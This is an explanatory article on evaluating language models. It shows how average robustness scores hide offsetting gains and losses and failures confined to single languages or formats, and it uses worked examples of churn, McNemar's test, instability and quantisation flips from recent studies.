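# How average robustness scores hide offsetting changes and failures in single languages or formats

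## What a robustness score averages

A robustness test checks whether an AI model performs as well after a change that should not matter. A tester runs the model on a fixed set of test cases, makes one change, such as adding typos or asking in another language, and runs the same cases again. For large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the result is usually a single number, the change in the average score.

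*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, stray spaces, paraphrases and similar small edits to well-known benchmarks (standard test sets), and average performance fell by as much as 21%. A single kind of edit changed the ranking of six freely downloadable models in 63% of cases. The average can also stay almost the same while individual answers change a great deal.

### Records, runs and deltas

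A record is one test case, made up of an input and its reference answer or grading rule. The baseline run scores every record under normal conditions. The perturbed run scores the same records again after applying the change under test, called the perturbation. A record's delta is its perturbed score minus its baseline score, so a positive delta is a gain and a negative delta is a loss.

Suppose a company tests a help-desk assistant on five questions. It asks each question twice, first typed cleanly and then with typos, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 100.

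| Record | Baseline | With typos | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reset a password | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 2. Change a delivery address | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| 3. Dispute a charge | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 4. Find an invoice | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| 5. Close an account | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 70 | 69 | −1 |

The assistant answered the disputed-charge question perfectly without typos but did worse with them. Anyone who sees only the averages in the bottom row will miss this and conclude that typos hardly matter. Because both runs used the same five questions, the company can compare them question by question, provided it keeps the individual scores.

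### Kinds of perturbation

| What changes | Example | What a good model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and typing | Swapped letters, missing punctuation | Give the same answer |
| Wording | A paraphrase of the question | Give the same answer |
| Irrelevant context | An unrelated paragraph before the question | Give the same answer |
| Language | The question in Swahili instead of English | Give the same content in the language requested |
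| Output format | A structured data file instead of plain prose | Give the same content in the new layout |
| Compression of the model | Internal numbers stored with fewer bits, to save memory | Give the same answer, or one equally good |
| New model version | The vendor retires the old model | Keep the right answers and correct the wrong ones |

The last two rows keep the input the same and change the model. Unlike the changes above it, a new version is meant to fix old mistakes, so some gains are intended. Losses are still unwelcome, especially to a business that built its software around the old behaviour.

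A tester who changes the input has to make sure that the correct answer should stay the same. Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. They had a language model check samples of every kind of edit, and three human experts check the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. Other rewrites, such as translating a text into another language and back, need closer checking. The result drifts further from the original when the two languages are more distant, according to the catalogue of *perturber* (2026), a service that generates such variants.

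Some stress tests change the correct answer on purpose. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applies seven families of perturbation to school mathematics problems. Six should leave the answer unchanged. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, for instance by removing a number it needs, so the model should refuse or point out the flaw. *AutoEvoEval* (Wu and Liu, 2025) includes an operation that reverses the logic of a multiple-choice question. This operation cut accuracy by 43.8 points on average, while adding related information to the answer options raised it by 9.3. The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 7.3 points over 22 operations, includes both. The change in accuracy after a reversal reveals little about whether the model can cope with noise, because the original and reversed questions are different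 questions.

### The common summaries

The mean delta is the average of all the deltas. For n records with deltas d₁ to dₙ,

mean delta = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n,

which always equals the average perturbed score minus the average baseline score. In the help-desk example it is −1.

The relative drop divides the fall by the starting score, so a fall from 70 to 69 is a drop of 1 − 69/70, or about 1.4%. It helps in comparing a strong model with a weak one, since losing five points from 90 matters less than losing five from 10. It is less suited to changes that can help as well as hurt. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that when a tester computes it record by record, a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, while the reverse movement counts as a rise of 700%. The ratio is undefined for a record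 that starts at zero, and earlier studies left such records out. With right-or-wrong grading, those are the only records on which a perturbation can correct a wrong answer.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides perturbed accuracy by baseline accuracy and caps the result at 1, which removes net gains from the score. A model that rises from 60% to 66% after rewording gets the same perfect score as a model that stays at 60%.

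Another summary is the share of correct answers that stay correct, which requires a pass mark. If 70 counts as correct in the help-desk example, records 1, 3 and 5 pass at baseline and two of them still pass with typos, so the share is 67%. Accuracy is three out of five in both runs, because record 2 starts to pass and record 3 starts to fail. A change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, is called a flip. Wu and Liu found that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, kept 91% of its correct answers when they reworded the questions and 73% when they scattered random characters through the text. This measure leaves out wrong answers that become right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on replacing one model with another, defines a related measure, the negative flip rate, as right-to-wrong flips divided by all records, which is one in five here.

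A composite score combines several such measures into one number using fixed weights. For example, *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of 0.8 for change of meaning, 0.1 for relative drop and 0.1 for amount of rewriting.

The names of these measures are not standard, so readers have to check the formula behind each one. Romanou and colleagues define the "drop" for a group of edits as the fall in score under the worst edit in the group. By that measure, word-level noise lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, averaged over six benchmarks. The mean drop over the same edits could not have been larger and would usually be smaller.

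### Gains minus losses

The mean delta has a second form, which explains most of its blind spots. Add up all the positive deltas and call the total G. Add up the sizes of all the negative deltas and call that total L. Records that did not move contribute nothing, so

mean delta = (G − L) / n.

In the help-desk example, G is 35 and L is 40, so (35 − 40) / 5 = −1. This shows only that the gain was 5 points smaller than the loss, and infinitely many other pairs of G and L give the same result.

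With right-or-wrong grading, the identity becomes the share of records that flip to right minus the share that flip to wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) uses it to compare two methods of finding the faulty step in a failed AI task, where the algebra is the same as for two runs of one model. GPT-4.1 and a simple word-counting classifier each found the fault in 82 of 163 cases, but only 36 of those cases were the same. Each method was right on 46 cases that the other got wrong, and these differences cancelled in the average.

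### Three patterns with the same mean

Take 1,000 records with scores from 0 to 100, and three perturbations that each produce a mean delta of −1.

| Pattern | Records that lose | Records that gain | Total losses | Total gains | Mean delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 lose 1 each | none | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 20 lose 50 each | none | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 120 lose 30 each | 130 gain 20 each | 3,600 | 2,600 | −1 |

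In A, every answer is one point worse, so the mean describes the change exactly. Hardly any user could see the difference, and the cause may be mundane, such as the grader marking down slightly longer answers.

In B, 980 records score the same as before and 20 drop by half the scale. If those 20 have nothing in common, the product has a new fault that affects one request in fifty. If they are all the Swahili records in the test, the model may have become nearly useless to people who write in Swahili, and the scores for other languages would not show it.

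A quarter of the records change in C. More of them improve than deteriorate, but the losses are larger. A person who uses the model for many different things might find it different but about as good as before, while someone who relies on it for one task may see it get much better or much worse. A company that had already checked the old answers has to check the new ones.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the same distinction for new model versions. A two-point gain could come from a small improvement on every question, a large improvement on a few, or improvement on some and deterioration on others. Cacioli compared the small, 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and its update, Llama 3.1, by asking each model 2,000 exam questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but 11.0% of the questions improved and 10.3% deteriorated by more than the study's threshold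 for measurement noise, which is pattern C with the sign reversed. The rest showed no reliable change.

Offsetting changes also occur in larger commercial models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They compared three upgrades on three benchmarks and found both reliable gains and reliable losses in all nine comparisons. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, while results got reliably worse on 8.3% of its prompts.

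A negative mean delta sets a minimum for total losses but almost no maximum. If the mean delta over 1,000 records is −1, the losses total at least 1,000 points. But the mean delta would also be −1 if 505 records fell from 100 to 0 and 495 rose from 0 to 100.

### Cancelling and dilution

The average hides the losses in patterns B and C for different reasons. In C, gains cancel the losses. B has no gains, but the average spreads a small group's losses over many records whose scores did not change. A group that makes up a share w of the records and has a mean delta of d adds w × d to the overall figure. If 2% of the records lose an average of 50 points, they lower the overall figure by 1 point.

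Dilution and cancelling respond differently to a bigger test. If the tester in B adds 9,000 records that the perturbation does not affect, the mean delta shrinks from −1 to −0.1, even though the 20 failing records are just as bad as before. Adding records to C in the same proportions leaves the mean delta unchanged, because gains and losses grow together. Cancelling disappears once the tester totals gains and losses separately. To deal with dilution, the tester needs separate results for each slice (a subset of records that share a property, such as a language or format), or at least a look at the worst-hit records. Two measures partly address these problems. Instability is the average size of the deltas, ignoring their signs, and worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the worst-hit share of records.

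Both problems can occur together when gains in one group cancel losses in another. In the tie that Xu and Gao describe, the word-counting classifier was right on 19 more of the faults that researchers had planted and 19 fewer of the faults that arose naturally.

Averaging over models also hides offsetting changes. When Wu and Liu translated the answer options of history questions between English and Chinese, accuracy rose by an average of 0.016 points across eight models. Six of the models lost accuracy and one did not change. The eighth, a small Llama model, gained 11.5 points, which offset the other models' losses.

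A change can also be diluted within a single record. Li and colleagues note that a summary can stay close to the original overall while one number, name or conclusion in it changes. If the grader scores overall similarity, that record's delta will be small even before averaging across records.

### When the mean is the right number

For some decisions, only the total matters. Suppose a firm uses a model to copy addresses from scanned forms, and a clerk takes half a minute to correct each wrong one. The amount the firm spends on corrections depends only on how many addresses are wrong. If one address becomes wrong and another becomes right, the two changes offset each other, so the firm only needs to know the change in accuracy.

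Averaging works when the errors are interchangeable. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) states this condition formally for models that sort cases into two classes: accuracy measures the harm done by wrong decisions only when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally harmful.

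Errors also differ in how much harm they do from one question to the next. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) assign a separate penalty to an error on each of 15,000 questions and prove that two systems with equal accuracy can differ in usefulness. In their tests, three models answered between 60.5% and 61.0% of the answerable questions correctly, but their usefulness scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unequal penalties probably don't explain the whole gap, since the models also differed in how often they declined questions that have no proper answer. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

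Even if every lost point does equal harm, the test average can misstate the loss for users when their mix of languages differs from the test's. Suppose the 20 failing records in pattern B are the Swahili ones. They make up 2% of the test, so a loss of 50 points per record lowers the test mean by one point. For a service where 30% of requests are in Swahili, the same loss per request lowers the average by 15 points.

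## Splitting a net change into gains and losses

A tester who has kept every record's score from both runs can count gains and losses separately. With right-or-wrong grading, each record belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the answer was right before the perturbation and whether it was right afterwards. Two of the groups contain the flips, which are answers that changed from wrong to right (gains) or from right to wrong (losses).

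### Matching the records

Counting gains and losses works only if both runs used the same records. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected published question-by-question results for language models and their compressed versions. For some tasks, a public leaderboard had tested the two versions on different questions, which readers could not tell from the published accuracies. Singh kept a question only if the full prompt was identical in both runs, and discarded a comparison if more than 1% of the shared questions failed this check. When the perturbation changes the prompt, the tester instead needs an identifier that links each altered record to its original.

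Some records have a score in only one run, or in neither. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) lost a few records because the model provider blocked them, and they counted only records with a score in both runs. Refusals and unreadable replies from the model itself need to stay in the count. Xu and Wu grade them as wrong, because software can do no more with an unreadable reply than with a wrong one. If a perturbation causes refusals and the tester drops the refused records, the count leaves out those losses.

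### The two-by-two table

Suppose a model answers 800 of a test's 1,000 records correctly at baseline. After the perturbation, it gets 60 of those 800 wrong and 55 of the other 200 right.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | 740 kept | 60 lost | 800 |
| Wrong at baseline | 55 gained | 145 neither | 200 |
| Total | 795 | 205 | 1,000 |

The labels come from *Polytropos* (2026), a study of how image-reading models describe cultural objects. Accuracy falls only slightly, from 80.0% to 79.5%, but 60 of the 1,000 records change from right to wrong and 55 change from wrong to right. Churn, the share of records that change in either direction, is (60 + 55) / 1,000, or 11.5%.

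A tester should publish both off-diagonal cells, the 60 and the 55, because readers can calculate the net change and the churn from them. Readers can't recover the two cells from the net change alone or the churn alone. A churn of 115 records, for example, could mean 115 losses and no gains.

Percentages of gains and losses need a stated denominator. The 60 losses are 6.0% of all records but 7.5% of the answers that were right at baseline, and the second figure is the relevant one for someone who relied on those answers. The 55 gains are 5.5% of all records and 27.5% of the answers that were wrong at baseline. Accuracy fell, but subtracting 7.5% from 27.5% would suggest a large improvement because the two percentages refer to groups of different sizes.

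The table misses changes from one wrong answer to another, because the record stays in the "neither" cell. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) counts these changes too. It reorders the options of multiple-choice questions and counts a flip whenever the model picks different content, so it doesn't need an answer key. Its flip rate is therefore at least as high as churn measured on the same orderings.

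### How much churn two accuracies allow

The two accuracies in the example, 80.0% and 79.5%, establish only that losses exceed gains by 5. Churn could be as low as 0.5%, with 5 losses and no gains. It would reach its maximum of 40.5% if the model corrected all 200 answers that were wrong at baseline and had 205 losses, leaving 795 correct answers. Any value between these limits is possible if it corresponds to whole numbers of gains and losses.

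For a baseline accuracy a and a perturbed accuracy b, written as fractions, the limits are

|a − b| ≤ churn ≤ the smaller of (a + b) and (2 − a − b).

Mitra and Mahmud give an identity that shows where the extra churn comes from:

churn = |net change| + 2 × the smaller of gains and losses,

with everything counted in records. Here that is 5 + 2 × 55 = 115. Each gain that offsets a loss leaves the net change alone and adds two flips.

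The upper limit on churn depends on accuracy. Two runs that both score 50% can differ on every record, while two runs that both score 98% can differ on at most 4%. A strong model will therefore often show less churn than a weak one because it has fewer wrong answers. Ok and colleagues tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks and found that flip rates fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The pattern held even where the upper limit did not restrict flip rates, so the limit does not explain all of it. Low churn does not prove quality either. Asking each question in two opposite orders and combining the results made answers steadier, partly because the models settled on the same wrong option.

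Real comparisons often contain far more churn than the net change in accuracy requires. Across the 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models in Singh's collection, the median churn was 12.0% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The median churn across the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a compressed model lost 34 of 198 questions and gained another 34. Singh warns against treating that case as typical, because equal counts arise more easily by chance in a small test and the compression came from an older, rougher generation. In newer releases from a commercial vendor, the median churn was 4.8% and the median accuracy change was 0.9 points, so the ratio between them was about the same.

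Churn also can't be added up over successive upgrades the way changes in accuracy can. On a hard mathematics test, Xu and Wu measured a gain of 7.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and a loss of 4.1 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The net change from the first model to the last was the sum of the two, a gain of 3.2 points. But 23% of questions changed reliably in the first step and 24% in the second, compared with only 15% between the first and last models, because some questions changed and then changed back. A company that skips a version therefore has to compare its current model directly with the one it plans to adopt.

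### What McNemar's test can show

The usual significance test for such a table is McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It starts from the assumption that the perturbation favours neither direction, so that each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. The test then asks whether the actual split is too uneven for that assumption. Its statistic is

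(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains),

which in the example is 25 / 115, or about 0.22. The conventional threshold for significance is 3.84, so a split of 60 to 55 gives no reason to think that accuracy has really fallen. The 885 records that kept their grade play no part in the calculation.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two probabilities. The flip probability is the chance that a record changes its grade, here 11.5%. The degradation probability is the chance that a flip is a loss, here 60 / 115, or 52%. Accuracy falls if and only if the degradation probability is above one half. The test checks only this condition, so a null result doesn't show how many records changed grade.

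The following three tables of results all have accuracies of 80.0% and 79.5%:

| Losses | Gains | Churn | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 5.00 |
| 60 | 55 | 11.5% | 0.22 |
| 205 | 200 | 40.5% | 0.06 |

For the same net change, the statistic gets smaller as churn grows, so the model with the most changed answers looks the least alarming. In Singh's extreme case, with 34 losses and 34 gains, the test returned a p-value of 1.0 even though a third of the answers had changed. That result is correct, because the test measures only whether losses and gains are out of balance. With only five flips, the formula is too rough. An exact coin-toss calculation gives a probability of about 6% for a split at least that uneven, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the standard corrections for small counts.

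The test works well for detecting a fall in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues compared a small Llama model with a version that stored some of its intermediate results less precisely. Accuracy over several benchmarks dropped by 0.79 points, and their one-sided version of the test gave a probability of about 1.7 in 100,000 that chance alone would produce such an uneven split. A comparison that treats the two accuracies as unrelated samples overstates the uncertainty and can miss such a drop. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found that, across 40 pairs of leaderboard results, the unpaired formula typically required more than twice as many records as the paired one.

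A null result does not even establish that accuracy is unchanged, since a small enough test will never find a difference. Singh recommends an equivalence test instead. The tester first declares a margin, such as 2 points, and then checks whether the data rule out any larger difference. With the usual 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero, the number of records needed is approximately

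6.18 × churn / margin²,

with churn and margin as fractions. At a churn of 11.5% and a margin of 2 points, that is about 1,780 records, so the 1,000 in the example are too few. At a churn of 40.5% it is about 6,260. The tester needs to know the churn even to plan a test of the average. Passing the equivalence test would still leave open how many individual answers had changed.

### Graded scores

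Many tasks aren't scored simply as right or wrong. A grader may give each answer a score from 0 to 100, or a tester may ask each question many times and record the percentage of correct replies. The deltas then vary in size, so instability and worst-tail degradation replace the two-by-two table.

Instability averages the unsigned deltas:

instability = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) / n.

For worst-tail degradation, the tester chooses a share of records, K%, and sorts the deltas from lowest to highest. The measure is the average of the first m deltas with its sign reversed, where m is K% of n rounded up:

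worst-tail degradation = −(d₍₁₎ + d₍₂₎ + … + d₍ₘ₎) / m.

Here d₍₁₎ is the lowest delta. The result can be negative if even the worst-hit records improved on average.

The three patterns from earlier, each with 1,000 records and a mean delta of −1, now look quite different:

| Pattern | Mean delta | Instability | Worst-10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all 1,000 records lose 1 point | −1 | 1 | 1 |
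| B: 20 records lose 50 points each | −1 | 1 | 10 |
| C: 120 records lose 30 each, 130 gain 20 each | −1 | 6.2 | 30 |

Instability identifies C, where gains and losses cancel, but does not distinguish A from B because neither contains any gains. The worst-10% loss distinguishes all three but still understates the damage in B. There, the worst 100 records include the 20 that lost 50 points and 80 that did not change, so the average loss is only 10 points. Over the worst 2%, it would be 50. Because the tail size affects the result this much, the tester should choose it before seeing the data.

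Readers can calculate the gains and losses from the mean delta and the instability. The average gain per record is (instability + mean delta) / 2, and the average loss is (instability − mean delta) / 2. For C, these are 2.6 and 3.6 points. When every score is either 0 or 100, instability equals churn.

### Nonsense text in front of a question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, introduced both measures in a test of irrelevant context. They generated strings of three to eight random letters, removed any that resembled common English words, and joined the rest into ten passages of gibberish, each 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) or about 21,000 characters long. A model that ignored the gibberish would give the same answers with or without it.

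They tried this on eight models and four sets of questions: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the other sets. Each model answered every question 20 times without the gibberish and 20 times with it, twice after each of the ten passages. The share of correct replies estimates the pass probability, which is the chance that the model answers that question correctly. They switched off step-by-step reasoning, or used its lowest setting where that wasn't possible.

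Each cell below gives the mean delta, the instability and the worst-10% loss, in percentage points. The last two are given after subtracting an estimate of the change that random sampling alone would produce.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 / 2.4 / 10.0 | +0.6 / 4.9 / 12.2 | 0.0 / 1.4 / 4.3 | −0.9 / 2.4 / 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 / 4.6 / 26.2 | −0.8 / 6.2 / 21.7 | −1.5 / 3.1 / 18.8 | +0.4 / 2.3 / 7.4 |
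| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 / 4.3 / 19.7 | −0.9 / 5.6 / 22.7 | −0.2 / 1.0 / 5.4 | −0.7 / 3.1 / 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 / 4.8 / 15.9 | −0.2 / 3.0 / 7.7 | −0.2 / 1.2 / 4.2 | −5.9 / 6.9 / 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 / 5.4 / 21.4 | +0.6 / 6.6 / 22.7 | −1.1 / 2.5 / 15.6 | −0.4 / 4.7 / 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 / 8.3 / 47.3 | −3.0 / 11.3 / 53.2 | 0.0 / 2.7 / 12.2 | −1.8 / 9.6 / 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 / 3.6 / 15.3 | −2.1 / 1.2 / 8.5 | −0.2 / 0.8 / 3.3 | −0.5 / 1.8 / 9.2 |
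| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 / 5.9 / 17.6 | +8.5 / 13.6 / 21.5 | +0.7 / 3.1 / 10.6 | −2.0 / 7.0 / 34.4 |

In 21 of the 32 cells, the average change is within one point of zero. The clearest case is GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro. Its average accuracy did not change, but the pass probability of a question shifted by an average of 4.3 points, and it fell by an average of 19.7 points on the 50 worst-hit questions. On MMLU-Pro, the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions together accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

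The instability of 1.2 for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA is too low, because the mean delta is −2.1 and an average of absolute changes can't be smaller than the absolute value of their mean. The raw instability was 6.6, so the correction for sampling noise evidently subtracted too much. Small differences between cells therefore deserve little weight.

Instability does not measure whether answers got better or worse. Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both had high instability on GPQA, but the gibberish mostly hurt Mistral and mostly helped Gemini. It also had odd effects on individual answers. When asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, GPT-5.4 picked Z, which is not a vowel, without the gibberish and the correct answer, E, with it. On another question, it worked out 22 / 2 + 9 correctly without the gibberish but wrote 11 + 9 = 19 with it. A language model examined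 a sample of GPT-5.4's degraded MMLU-Pro answers, and 62% of the new errors it identified were calculation slips.

#### Which questions change

Zhang and colleagues correlated the deltas of every pair of models and found an average correlation of 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Noise alone does not explain this result, because each model's own deltas were fairly repeatable when the researchers split the replies into two halves. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models on MMLU-Pro would have shown up as at least 0.22. A list of one model's fragile questions is therefore little use for predicting where another will fail.

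Which questions are affected also depends on the context. When the pseudo-words were replaced with random web pages, random tokens or earlier questions and answers, GPT-5.4's deltas on MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.37 on average between types of context, so the affected questions overlapped only in part. Length mattered too. Even ten tokens of gibberish produced some instability, but GPT-5.4's deltas at ten tokens had almost no correlation (0.08) with its deltas at 10,000.

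#### Reasoning and training

Letting models reason reduced both instability and worst-tail losses. GPT-5.4 had much lower instability and worst-tail losses at a low reasoning setting than with reasoning off, although going from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail loss further. GPT-4.1 has no such setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step. On MMLU-Pro, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-10% loss from 19.7 to 6.4. The mean delta was 0.0 with and without the instruction, so the average did not reflect the improvement.

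Post-training, which turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant, had the opposite effect. The researchers compared two freely downloadable models with their versions before post-training. In these tests, they read the probability of the correct option directly from each model, which avoids sampling noise.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean delta | Instability | Worst-10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
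| Qwen3.5-9B, before | 72.5 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after | 73.8 | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, before | 58.5 | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, after | 78.5 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

Gemma became slightly more robust by its mean delta, but the loss on its worst-hit questions rose by 16 points. Part of that rise may reflect its higher accuracy, since a model with more right answers has more that can become wrong. Higher accuracy can hardly explain the result for Qwen, whose accuracy barely changed.

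#### Two limits of the measures

A model that gets almost everything wrong will look stable. GPT-4.1 answered only 3.8% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly without the gibberish prefix, so its average loss could not have exceeded 3.8 points, and its instability of 1.0 on that benchmark is not evidence of robustness. GPT-5.5's instability of 2.4 on SimpleQA is more informative because that model answered 50.0% correctly without the prefix.

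The order of averaging also matters. Zhang and colleagues average a question's results over all ten passages, subtract the baseline, and then take the absolute value. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time at baseline, always after five of the passages and never after the other five. The average over the passages is still 50%, so the question adds nothing to instability or to the worst-tail loss. If they had taken the absolute value for each passage separately, the question would have contributed 50 points to instability. Apart from sampling noise, their instability is therefore a lower limit on the average size of the change from a single passage. Taking absolute values earlier would have required many more replies, because they had only two for each question and passage, too few to estimate a pass probability well.

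### Recovered and regressed answers

The same counting helps people who change a prompt on purpose. In automatic prompt optimisation, one model repeatedly rewrites the instructions for another and keeps the version that scores best. Mitra and Mahmud used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for the smaller models GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. They call a change from wrong to right a recovery and a change from right to wrong a regression. The table compares the original prompt with the final one on questions that GPT-5 had not seen.

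| Task | Model | Records | Recovered | Regressed | Net | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 23.3% |
| Removing private details | GPT-4o mini | 38 | 7 | 3 | +4 | 26.3% |
| Removing private details | GPT-4.1 mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 26.3% |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o mini | 42 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 23.8% |
| Following instructions | GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 33.3% |
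| Hearsay rule in US law | GPT-4o mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 34.7% |
| Hearsay rule in US law | GPT-4.1 mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 26.5% |
| Exam questions, six subjects | GPT-4o mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 13.7% |
| Exam questions, six subjects | GPT-4.1 mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +9 | 6.4% |

In five of the nine rows, churn was at least five times the net change. On the hearsay task, 17 of GPT-4o mini's 49 answers flipped, but it ended up with only one fewer correct answer. Churn alone doesn't distinguish gains from losses. In the rows on private details, both models had ten flips, but one gained ten correct answers and lost none, while the other lost three that had been right.

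These are small tests from single runs, and some of the flips would have happened anyway. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on the 42 instruction-following questions, one answer flipped, compared with ten after GPT-5 rewrote the prompt for the same model. They ran this check on only one task.

They also tested whether showing GPT-5 its recoveries and regressions would lead to better prompts. In five runs on the hearsay task, an average of 3.1 of the 25 working examples flipped per round with this feedback, compared with 5.2 without it. But the final prompt was no better, and accuracy on unseen questions fell by more than five points either way.

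Some gains come from a change in format rather than better reasoning. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, evaluate a way of adjusting a model's internal numbers and divide the "gained" cell into reasoning fixes and format fixes. A reasoning fix replaces a wrong answer with a right one. A format fix applies where the original model already had the right answer but wrote it in a form that the strict grader rejected. On school mathematics problems, format fixes made up a visible part of the gains for the stronger models, which had originally given more right answers than their baseline scores showed.

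## Why gains and losses nearly cancel

In many of the comparisons described so far, gains offset most of the losses, even though a random disturbance should do more harm than good. On a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer has only a one-in-three chance of making it right. Most models also have more right answers than wrong ones, which leaves more room for losses than for gains.

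### Wrong answers are closer to a tie

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) examined this puzzle and introduced "flips" as a measure for compressed language models. The study compared five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, with their quantised versions, which store the model's internal numbers with fewer bits. Across six quantisation schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy usually moved by less than one point and rarely by much more than two, but the flip rate, which is the same as churn, reached 13.6%.

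Their explanation depends on the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. Quantisation shifts all the probabilities a little, which can swap the top two options if they are nearly tied, but not if the first is far ahead. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, the largest Llama model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. The other four models showed the same pattern.

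Wrong answers should therefore change more often, and they did. Each cell below gives the percentages of right and wrong MMLU answers that changed, in that order. Bitsandbytes, GPTQ and AWQ are quantisation tools.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Yi 6B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 4.7 / 7.9 | 3.2 / 7.7 | 3.0 / 7.2 | 2.8 / 9.1 | 1.6 / 7.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 9.3 / 15.3 | 6.1 / 14.4 | 3.7 / 9.5 | 8.6 / 20.7 | 5.8 / 18.4 |
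| AWQ, 4-bit | 8.5 / 14.9 | 6.0 / 14.6 | 3.8 / 9.5 | 6.8 / 17.6 | 3.4 / 12.7 |
| Bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 12.8 / 19.9 | 8.7 / 16.9 | 5.0 / 13.2 | 10.3 / 23.9 | 6.0 / 19.4 |

Wrong answers changed 1.6 to 4.9 times as often as right ones. Some changed to another wrong option, so not all of these changes are gains.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a later study, turns the margin explanation into a formula for reward models, which score two replies to predict which one people would prefer. It treats quantisation as random noise added to the margin. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of a flip is 50% at a margin of zero, 16% at σ and 2% at 2σ. In all 30 combinations of model and quantisation method in the main test, at least 88.9% of flips had margins below 2σ. The formula predicted somewhat more flips than occurred.

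### Working out the balance

Three ratios determine how far gains offset losses:

gains / losses = (wrong answers / right answers at baseline) × (change rate of wrong answers / change rate of right answers) × (share of changed wrong answers that become right).

We can calculate all three factors from the results Dutta and colleagues report for the 4-bit bitsandbytes version of Llama 2 70B. The original model got 63.2% of MMLU questions right, so the ratio of wrong to right answers was 36.8 / 63.2, or 0.58. Wrong answers changed about 2.6 times as often as right ones, and half of the changed wrong answers became right. Gains were therefore about 76% of losses (0.58 × 2.6 × 0.5).

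The next table starts from the naive assumptions and corrects them one at a time. All figures are percentages of the whole test.

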